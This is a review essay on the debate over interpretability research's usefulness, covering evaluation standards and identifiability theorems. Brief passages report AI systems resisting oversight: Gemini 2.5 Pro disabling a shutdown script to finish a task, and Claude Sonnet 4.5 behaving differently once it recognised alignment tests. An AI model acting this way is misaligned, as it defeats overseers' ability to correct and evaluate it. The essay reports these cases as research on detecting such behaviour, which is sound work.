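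Many researchers test their methods on networks that classify handwritten digits, but success there may not carry over to larger models. Räuker and colleagues give the example of capsule networks, whose design makes them easier to interpret. They classify digits impressively, but nobody had made them competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, let alone on ImageNet, the much larger collection that was the standard test for image classifiers.

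Casper thought toy tasks also made the hardest step in explaining a circuit look easy. That step is guessing the circuit's algorithm, which a researcher has to do before testing the guess. Guessing is easy if a person could program the task by hand, but engineers use neural networks for tasks that nobody can. He compared the guessing to program synthesis, the long-standing problem of getting a computer to write a program from a description of what it should do. Methods for program synthesis had not scaled to large problems. If he is right, explaining ten simple circuits is weak evidence that anyone can explain a complicated one.

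One commenter on *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post in Casper's 2023 series, pointed out that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper agreed, but said that toy work should eventually lead to competitive tools, and he saw no clear trend toward such tools after six years of research on circuits.

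He also thought that safety researchers working on mechanistic interpretability should focus on automating the guesses. Another commenter considered this slightly too strict. How fast the human labour grows with the size of the network is what matters. If it grew with the logarithm of the number of parts, a network with a billion parts would take only one and a half times the labour of a network with a million. In 2022, though, researchers were spending many hours on networks and subnetworks that performed very simple tasks, and nothing suggested that their labour would grow so slowly.

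### Failures that nobody thought to look for

A method that needs a dataset can only describe how the network behaves on that dataset. Räuker and colleagues use offensive speech as their example. No dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, and nobody can write a rule that identifies them all, but people usually recognise one when they see it. A tool that generated new inputs on which the model fails would be valuable, because a person could judge each one.

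This is the most solid of the premises, and it limits what many methods can do without making them useless. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow did so on ordinary photographs, and a saliency map for one of those photographs could reveal the mistake. The survey also leaves out some of the tools that do best by its own standard. Räuker and colleagues suggest that synthesising adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a network fail) may be an especially general way to discover new failures, but they do not cover it because it is not an inner method.

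They partly excuse the field on benchmarks, because some methods explain a single output and others the whole network, so one test would not suit them all. They propose planting flaws in networks and measuring how well each tool helps people find the flaws. In 2023, Casper and others built a benchmark of this kind with trojans.

### Casper's check of four papers

Casper (2023) extended the complaint in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, writing that interpretability research, both in AI safety and in general, was "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". He admitted that the wording was deliberate bait and promised nuance in later posts.

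In one of those posts, he tried to show that poor evaluation was normal. To avoid choosing the examples himself, he searched the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, for titles containing "interpretability" and found four.

- Kong and Chaudhuri measured how much individual training images influence an autoencoder's treatment of new ones, using digits and CIFAR-10. One of their checks was that an image should have a strong influence on itself, which Casper called trivial. Another relied on whether the images looked similar. In the last, the method flagged unusual images only slightly more often than ordinary ones.
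- Arenas and colleagues designed a logical language for stating properties of models. Their only experiments timed how long it took to check such statements on decision trees. Casper allowed that the paper was meant as theory, but agreed with a reviewer who could not imagine anyone using it.
- Pan and colleagues made an image model faster by having it skip redundant patches of a picture. They then presented maps of the remaining patches as explanations and said that these were "obviously" better than the alternatives. Casper looked at the maps and didn't find it obvious.
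- Ismail and colleagues trained networks to produce cleaner saliency maps and measured whether the maps covered the important features. This was quantitative, but the measure was close to what they had trained for, and they compared their method with a random baseline and not with earlier methods.

Casper concluded that none of the four connected its method to anything of practical value. He also criticized a 2021 paper of his own for relying only on proxy measures.

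Casper's sample of four papers is too small to establish much. If half of all such papers met his standard, a random sample of four would contain none that did about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), so the result is some evidence against a field in which most papers pass. But if three in ten met it, the sample would contain none about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), so the check can't distinguish a field where no papers test for usefulness from one where three in ten do. The sample also came from one year of one conference, and Casper was the only judge.

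Casper's standard was also much stricter than the one Nauta and colleagues used. They would probably have counted the paper by Ismail and colleagues among the 58% with a quantitative evaluation, but Casper failed it because its evaluation measured nothing an engineer would want. The two judgments are compatible, since a paper can contain measurements without showing that its method is useful.

### Whether missing tools are a sign of failure

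Casper asked why there weren't more interpretability tools that helped in the real world if the research was supposed to help make powerful AI safe. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested several possible reasons. Researchers might have a clear plan that still lacked some component, in which case the lack of tools would not worry him. They might only have a rough feeling that this sort of work had to help eventually, or they might be doing it because it was interesting or prestigious.

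Greenblatt thought the rough feeling was very common, even among people whose aim was to prevent an AI catastrophe. He was somewhat worried that it led to a very poor use of people and money, although he didn't think it was clearly a bad bet. This is a partial defence at best, because it explains how useful research could have produced no tools yet, but Greenblatt concedes that much of the field may not fit the explanation.

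Casper asked for an example of the clear plan, and Nanda offered superposition. Researchers can't make much sense of a language model's circuits until they can separate the overlapping concepts, so Anthropic's interpretability team concentrated on that problem. Lawrence Chan agreed that superposition almost entirely blocked the standard approach. It is a good example because it identifies the obstacle and what should become possible once it is removed.

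Greenblatt also objected to Casper's starting point, that interpretability uncontroversially mattered for safety. He thought one could plausibly argue that nothing would turn out to matter much beyond training an AI and running it to see what it does. He also thought the field might already be getting too much effort, but he cared more about the quality and direction of the work than about how many people did it. On both points he was, if anything, more sceptical than Casper.

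The two sides were closer than the word "unproductive" suggests. Räuker and colleagues accept that small-scale methods can inspire later work, and write that "a number of techniques have now proven their worth for practical insights and debugging". Their examples include using interpretability tools to design new adversarial inputs and to edit a network by hand with predictable results. These examples are consistent with calling the research "largely unproductive", but not with calling it simply "unproductive". On AXRP (2023), a podcast about risks from AI, Casper said he wanted some mix of basic science and engineering, with many people working on engineering if highly capable AI might arrive soon. So he and his critics disagreed mainly about how much exploratory work was too much, and nobody in the exchange offered a way to calculate that.

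### The charge of isolation and renaming

Casper also criticized researchers in AI safety, a community he belongs to. In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* he describes a few closely connected groups who concentrated on circuits and a handful of related methods. He had often heard members advise junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time on the literature. Of the survey's 21 subsections on methods, only one was about circuits, and only four drew substantially on the community's work. Räuker and colleagues chose the subsections themselves, so the count shows that many other kinds of method existed, but not how many results each kind produced or how good they were.

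He argued that isolation had led the community to reinvent or rename ideas. His main example was superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were writing in 2012 about "entanglement", in which a network spreads its representation of one thing over several neurons and mixes it with representations of other things. A large literature on disentanglement followed. A 2016 paper on word meanings by Arora and colleagues already used the words "polysemous" and "superposition". The OpenAI researchers who popularized the term "polysemantic neurons" barely discussed the older work in their 2017 and 2020 articles, though some of them discussed it more thoroughly in 2022.

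"Entanglement" and "superposition" are not quite synonyms, however. If a network merely entangles two concepts across two neurons, a researcher could in principle give each concept its own neuron. That is impossible in superposition, because the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Casper's term "entanglement" is therefore closer to polysemanticity than to superposition, though he equates it with both. But he also cites a 1989 paper by Thorpe on "distributed coding", which describes networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so that idea was old too.

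His other examples vary in strength. In 2022 Anthropic made a language model's neurons easier to interpret by having the neurons in a layer compete with each other. AlexNet, an image classifier, had used a form of this competition in 2012, and Casper thought Anthropic's paper made the technique look newer than it was. He also would have preferred the name "contrastive probing" for "contrast consistent search", a method for training a probe without labels, though he described this objection as a nitpick.

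One commenter objected that groups often work on the same idea under different names, and asked for an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments. Casper replied that the difference in terminology had confused him and was producing redundant work, but he didn't name such a paper. Another commenter asked why the Redwood researchers behind causal scrubbing, a way of testing claims about circuits, had not engaged with closely related academic work on causal abstraction. One of them answered that they knew that work well and considered their own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it, so the omission was due to carelessness rather than the ignorance Casper suspected.

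By 2025 the groups were at least writing papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has many authors, including Casper and Nanda, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. One joint paper doesn't prove that people read each other's work, but it would be odd to keep calling the groups isolated.

### The premises in 2025 and 2026

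The premise about toy models is now the weakest. Researchers routinely study large language models, and Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to Claude, a commercial product. The Claude study also weakens the claim that nobody combines tools, since researchers used the autoencoder to find the Golden Gate Bridge direction and steering to show what it did. It partly answers the complaint about labour too, because training finds the dictionary automatically, although a person or another model still has to interpret each item.

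Autoencoders are still limited by their datasets. An autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations on some collection of text, and training does not push it to include a concept that never appears in that text. A hidden behaviour with an unusual trigger could therefore be missing from the dictionary.

Evaluation is still a weak point. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, examined when interpretability methods identify and disentangle known concepts, and concluded that the field needs evaluations that involve several concepts. An evaluation with only one concept can't show whether a direction that changes a sentence's tense also changes its tone. Their title uses the vocabulary of disentanglement that Casper had accused safety researchers of ignoring. By contrast, Christopher Potts of Stanford, in the notes to his song *Methodological disaster zone*,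 complains of hand-wringing over methods and "minor research setbacks".

Cammarata's reversal on neuron 4e:55 is a good reason to keep worrying about hypotheses being treated as conclusions. Whether or not he is right, the original examples of cats and cars did not settle how to interpret the neuron. He also rejects superposition, the obstacle that Nanda had given as the best explanation for the shortage of tools.

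That reason is weaker now in any case. In 2023 researchers could say that they were still building the component they needed, but sparse autoencoders have since given them a way to separate overlapping concepts, so it is fair to ask what engineers have done with them. The premise that engineers seldom use interpretability tools was always too broad, because it included attribution methods, which Barez and colleagues describe as widely used for debugging. It is still a serious criticism of the inner methods that Räuker and colleagues reviewed. In 2026 Barez and colleagues asked whether people could do safety tasks just as well without those methods.

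## Criteria for practical understanding

Between 2017 and 2026, researchers proposed at least six standards for judging interpretability research. They disagree mainly about whether an explanation has to be useful, true, or both.

### Tests with users, with volunteers and with nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They described three kinds of test, which require different amounts of resources.

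In application-grounded evaluation, researchers give the explanation to its intended users while they do their real job. If a method is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the researchers measure whether doctors diagnose it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the explanation compared with ones written by people, because a colleague's note might help the doctor more.

Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary volunteers and a simplified task. A volunteer might read a loan applicant's record and an explanation, then predict what the model decided. In a harder version, the volunteer says which change to the record would have reversed the decision. Researchers can also show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better, but this measures little more than preference.

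Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores the explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of branches in a decision tree. This takes little time or money, and it suits methods that are too immature for a study with people. Otherwise it makes most sense once experiments have validated the proxy, for example by showing that people understand smaller trees better.

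Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that the claim should match the test. A researcher who has produced smaller decision trees can claim only that the trees are smaller, and needs to test them with doctors before claiming that doctors will benefit. The same rule applies to a sparse autoencoder that rewrites activations with fewer dictionary items. Fewer items are not evidence of better understanding until someone shows that people do better with them.

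"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that not every system needs an explanation. Machines that sort mail by postal code work well enough without one. Explanations help when nobody can fully specify what the system should do, as with a "fair" loan decision, because a person may notice a problem that the formal objective left out.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

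*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that a successful test with real users can't establish that an explanation is faithful. It describes a hypothetical system that answers questions and highlights parts of the text as its reasons. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

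Building exactly this system would require already knowing which answers were wrong, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a weaker version of the effect is likely. If explanations look even slightly more convincing when the model is right, users will do better with them, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

They conclude that human judgment should play no part in tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand it and wouldn't need the explanation. A convincing but false explanation may be worse than none, for example if a judge relies on it to decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and calls its pursuit an ethical issue.

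Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without asking people to judge it. One method is to erase the words that the explanation marks as important and check whether the model's answer changes, then erase the unimportant words instead and check that it doesn't. This method assumes that each word contributes independently, which is false for a phrase like "not bad".

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to judging explanations as either faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, but left defining a formal measure to later work.

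### Predict, edit or replace

Casper judged explanations as an engineer would in his 2023 series, counting them as good to the extent that they are useful. He wanted to know how well a tool, compared with its competitors, helps a person or an automated process do one of three things:

- predict how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs, for instance by finding a trojan, which is a hidden trigger that someone deliberately trained into it
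- control the network by editing it, for instance by removing the trojan
- replace the network, or part of it, with something simpler that does the same job, such as a short program

Ratings of how satisfying an explanation feels, which some published frameworks include as "persuadability", do not meet this standard. Casper also criticized Anthropic's 2022 evaluation of its easier-to-read neurons, which measured only how easily people could form hypotheses about what the neurons did. He was not impressed when a method scored well on the quantity it was trained to optimize, unless that quantity was exactly what an engineer cared about.

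However, an explanation can be useful without being true. If the random highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's example kept exposing wrong answers on unfamiliar questions, Casper would have little reason to reject them.

### Proxy tasks and decisions

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out another standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, having just given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. A project should have a real goal, or "North Star", which researchers usually can't test yet because it concerns future models. They therefore choose a proxy task that they can score objectively today. To check the choice, they imagine succeeding at the task and ask whether they would then believe they were closer to the real goal. If not, they need a different task.

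If the real goal is to stop future models behaving differently when they notice a test, suppressing that behaviour in a current model is a good proxy task, because success is some reason to expect the method to work on later models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 already behaved differently when it noticed a test. It misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but it was very good at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. That score still needs checking because, as Google DeepMind notes, the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it would then have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal, though the team doubts that this happened.

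Reducing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error fails as a proxy task. An error of zero would be wonderful, but the team couldn't say what a slightly smaller non-zero error would allow anyone to do.

A proxy task can test understanding. In one such task, a group trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Even a single prediction can be evidence of understanding if it could turn out false and is about more than interpretability's own concepts. For example, "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often" is better evidence than "this dictionary item is causally meaningful".

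The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. It studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. A circuit diagram of the behaviour would be worth the effort only if it added something to what these simple steps had shown.

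In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call a finding actionable if it informs a decision that somebody would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They grade work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well experiments support it. A method for editing a fact in a language model, with exact instructions and evidence that it works, scores well on both criteria, while a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores badly on both.

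They want such evidence to show that the method beats prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), because comparing interpretability methods only with each other is "grading on a curve". Any edit to the model should leave unrelated abilities intact, and the finding should hold for other inputs and models. If the explanation is for people, it should help them do their task better.

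The standard is broader than Casper's because the action needn't involve controlling or replacing a network. Orgad and colleagues count as actionable the research that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. They would not call a correct circuit diagram actionable if nobody could do anything with it, though they want exploratory work to continue. In practice, it is hard to know what somebody would have done without the research. A developer who retrains a classifier after seeing a saliency map might have retrained it anyway, so the researcher would need to compare her with developers who had no map.

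### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more concerned with what researchers may claim than with whether anyone can use it. They apply the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates claims about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Let *h* be a language model's activations at some layer, and let *y* record whether the model refuses a request. The claims are then:

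association: P(*y* | *h*) ≠ P(*y*)

intervention: P(*y* | do(*h* = *h*′)) ≠ P(*y*)

counterfactual: on prompt *x*₀, which the model answered, it would have refused if *h* had been *h*′

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the activations by hand. A probe that predicts refusals from *h* supports the association claim that refusal can be read from this layer. It doesn't establish that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier layer might affect both *h* and the refusal. Steering supports the intervention claim that changing this layer changes refusals on the tested prompts. The layer may not be the only refusal mechanism, since changes elsewhere might work equally well. The counterfactual claim concerns one prompt and may not hold for others.

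Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study and compared the wording with what each method could show. Around half of the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The figure depends on how the annotators interpreted everyday verbs, and it does not show that half of the results were wrong. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

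Their criterion allows some results that Casper would consider useless. For example, "refusal is readable from this layer" is a legitimate claim if the probe works, whether or not anyone can use it. The criterion also rules out exaggerated descriptions of useful tools, such as calling a steering vector the model's "honesty variable" only because it makes answers more honest.

They criticize proxy tasks for a similar reason. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Google DeepMind recommends continuing to look for ways the proxy could mislead and testing on different data. Joshi and colleagues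 want researchers to state in advance which assumptions a result depends on, so that they can predict when it will fail.

### Casper's dog neuron

Casper's tests of a supposed dog neuron range from looking at a synthesised image to removing the neuron and finding that only dog recognition suffers. How much a researcher learns from each test depends on which of the six criteria is used.

| Criterion | The image looks like a dog | The neuron fires on dogs | Removal affects only dogs |
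|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | An impression | A test without people | A test without people |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Plausible | May still be unfaithful | Some support for faithfulness |
| Casper | A hypothesis | Too weak | Passes, as a predictable edit |
| Google DeepMind | A hypothesis | A weak prediction, confirmed | A better prediction, if it serves a real goal |
| Orgad and colleagues | No action | No action | A tested edit without an outside purpose |
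| Joshi and colleagues | This image activates the neuron | Dogs are partly readable from the neuron | Removing the neuron impairs dog recognition on the tested pictures |

A hypothetical example shows why firing on dogs is weak evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs contain dogs, and the neuron fires on 45 of those and on 45 of the other 950. It responds to 90% of the dog photographs and about 5% of the rest, so the researcher's prediction was correct, but half of the photographs that activate it contain no dog. It might respond to collars or fur, or to cats as well as dogs. She can claim that the neuron firing raises the chance that a photograph contains a dog from 5% to 50%.

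Removing the neuron gives much stronger evidence, because it shows that the network relies on the neuron, but it doesn't show that the neuron is enough to produce the answer "dog". To test that, the researcher could force the neuron on while showing the network a wok. She should also check related categories separately, since the average over everything else could stay the same even if the network became much worse at recognizing wolves. And if every dog in her pictures had fur and nothing else did, removing a fur neuron would give the same result.

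For a single photograph, she can rerun the network with the neuron switched off and see whether the answer changes. Joshi and colleagues point out that counterfactual claims also need a model of what stays fixed. For example, later layers may partly compensate for the missing neuron, and she has to decide whether to let them.

The experiment is less impressive as engineering, because the simplest way to stop a classifier from answering "dog" is to delete "dog" from its list of categories. Removing the neuron would be more valuable as practice for a harder problem, such as removing a dangerous ability from a language model, where there is no single output to delete. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also point out that nobody used the explanation. To show that dog neurons help people debug classifiers, a researcher would still have to test them with people who are doing that work.

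### Good scores and basic science

Critics of these practical standards worry that researchers will raise their scores and stop trying to understand anything. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability methods have to compete with simple methods that don't carry the same extra burdens. The work that wins this comparison then survives, even if it explains nothing.

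Google DeepMind concedes part of this, warning that researchers who push too hard on a proxy task will overfit to its quirks. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda defended objective tasks as a way for researchers to avoid fooling themselves. He also wants the work connected to a real goal, because a true insight isn't necessarily useful. This is a good answer to the charge of chasing a fixed benchmark, but it is less reassuring about future models, because nobody can yet check whether a proxy task resembles the problem those models will pose.

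Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) makes the case for basic science with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a similar chance to ask what thinking is.

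One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post. With that correction, the story is a weaker argument against proxy tasks in general. Galileo's observations addressed a specific question, whether the Earth orbits the Sun, and would have satisfied anyone who only wanted a result that could have turned out differently, but not anyone who demanded immediate practical use. The story is also a single famous success, so it can't show how often undirected research succeeds.

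Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its team members disagree about how many. It argues that the field already does more of this than it should, because researchers enjoy it. It advises researchers to explore freely for a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm any insight.

The Google DeepMind team also describes a project that it thinks might have gone nowhere if it had followed this advice and begun with a proxy task. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in a model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant persona. After that, they arrived at objective questions, such as whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to manipulate with cleverly worded prompts. The Google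 DeepMind team attributes some of the group's success to unusually good judgment and early access to new models. The example supports using tasks to check exploratory findings rather than to choose every step. Orgad and colleagues likewise don't require all research to be immediately actionable.

### A checklist for the evidence

- *Control*: does the method find nothing when there is nothing to find? If it also finds "dog neurons" in a network with random weights, it is unreliable.
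- *Known answer*: can it find a flaw or a goal that somebody planted in the model?
- *Baseline*: does it beat the simplest alternative, such as rewording the prompt or deleting "dog" from the list of categories?
- *Unfamiliar data*: does the explanation still hold for inputs unlike those that the researchers used to find it?
- *A user who acts*: did the explanation lead somebody to do something differently, and did that improve the result?

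## Theoretical limits on what an explanation can establish

An experiment can show that a particular explanation is wrong. Some mathematical results show that a whole type of explanation cannot answer the question it is used to answer, because the same evidence fits several incompatible answers equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability. For example, if a doctor knows only that a patient has a fever, the cause could be flu or malaria, and a more precise thermometer won't tell her which. She needs a different test or an assumption, such as that the patient has never been anywhere malaria spreads.

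### Attribution scores and small changes

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would have helped. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two of the most popular attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot be relied on to answer this. Both methods compare the input with a reference input, such as an all-black picture, called the baseline (here the word doesn't mean a rival method). SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the real input.

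The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of examples).
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

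If there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score. Let *x* be an applicant's income, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and her income is 1, and let two models compute her loan score:

*f*(*x*) = *x*, so *f*(1) − *f*(0) = 1, and the slope at 1 is +1

*g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*², so *g*(1) − *g*(0) = 1, and the slope at 1 is 3 − 4 = −1

Income gets an attribution of 1 in both models. If her income rises to 1.1, however, *f* rises to 1.1 and *g* falls to 0.88. The attribution correctly measures how much the output differs from the baseline, but it doesn't show how a small raise would change the output.

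The theorem generalises this example. For any behaviour near the input, such as "rises with income", and any attribution score, a rich enough class of models contains a model with both, because the model's behaviour elsewhere can be adjusted to produce that score. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the input, and some of the baseline lies outside a small neighbourhood of the input. Second, the class includes models that behave as chosen inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but a class that contains only linear models doesn't.

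Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has some rule for guessing whether the output rises or falls with income. Then, in the worst case over all such models,

chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule is guaranteed to beat it.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks do better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, then compared the attributions with what happened when they varied one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it may seem, because each feature was a single pixel and people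 usually read saliency maps by region.

The gradient always gives the correct effect of a small enough change, since it is the slope at the input. For larger changes, the reliable method is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, assuming a limit on how steeply its output can change. In their example, which involves ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, about 20,000 runs detect the sensitivity over 90% of the time with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature would need only five runs (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together.

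The theorem therefore shows that a common way of reading the scores is unsafe. Bilodeau and colleagues cite, for example, a study of cancer trials that took attributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The scores still validly divide up the difference from the baseline. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for correlated features, but shows that scoring groups of features avoids the problem.

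### Dictionaries learned without labels

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find which concepts a network represents. Like earlier disentanglement methods, sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

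They suppose that a few independent hidden factors generate the data, for example the size and brightness of a shape in a picture. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each factor. The theorem says that, for two or more factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on all the old ones while the overall distribution stays exactly the same. If size *z*₁ and brightness *z*₂ follow independent bell curves with the same spread, one such mixture is

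*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

The two *u*'s also follow independent bell curves with that spread. A program that draws shapes from *u*₁ and *u*₂ can produce exactly the same collection of pictures as one that draws them from size and brightness. A model trained only on the pictures can't be used to determine which program made them, even with unlimited data, so its representation will be entangled with respect to at least one of the two pairs of variables.

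Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They also found no evidence that disentanglement made later learning easier. But they stressed that the theorem covers arbitrary data, and that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

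Sparse autoencoders do make such an assumption, that only a few concepts are active at a time. This can rule out the mixtures. If size and brightness never varied in the same picture, describing each picture would take only one original factor but both mixed ones, so the penalty for using many factors would favour the originals.

A classical result states when a sparse description is unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives it in terms of the *spark* of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of items that can cancel each other out:

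if spark > 2*m*, then no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most *m* items

An activation has at most one description that uses *m* or fewer dictionary items, provided that no set of 2*m* or fewer items can be combined with nonzero weights to give zero. If there were two such descriptions, subtracting one from the other would produce a set that breaks this condition. This result takes the dictionary as given, and recovering the right dictionary requires stronger assumptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet understand well whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn satisfy conditions of this kind.

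Real concepts may also violate the assumption. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that correlated or hierarchical concepts can support substantially different dictionaries. For example, every poodle is a dog, so a dictionary with the items "dog" and "poodle" uses both to represent a poodle, while one with "poodle" and "dog other than a poodle" uses only one. Sparsity favours the second dictionary even if the network treats all dogs alike.

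Joshi and colleagues describe a variant called the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But it won't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

These results limit what researchers can claim about a dictionary, but the dictionary can still be useful. Anthropic could use the Golden Gate Bridge direction to change Claude's behaviour even if another dictionary would have divided the concept differently. The claim that the dictionary lists *the* concepts Claude uses is much stronger, and it depends on assumptions about those concepts that nobody has verified.

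### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Circuit researchers can intervene on a network as well as observe it, so they might hope to avoid this problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that hope on networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. An algorithm can do this in several ways, for example:

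(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

A mechanistic explanation has to specify which algorithm the network runs and where each step happens. Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies for finding one.

One strategy starts by finding a circuit. When every possible subnetwork was run on its own, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, there were on average 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

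In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they replace some neurons' activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. These counts leave out networks with no valid explanation, and those for the first strategy are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits.

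The figures result partly from a strict definition, which counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. That might not bother somebody who only wants to know the algorithm. But the network also passed the tests for two different algorithms, which is harder to dismiss. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, because no single candidate was simplest.

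It isn't obvious how this carries over to language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which should also reduce the number of explanations, but their enormous size should increase it. Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, so they usually search with shortcuts and may never see the alternative explanations.

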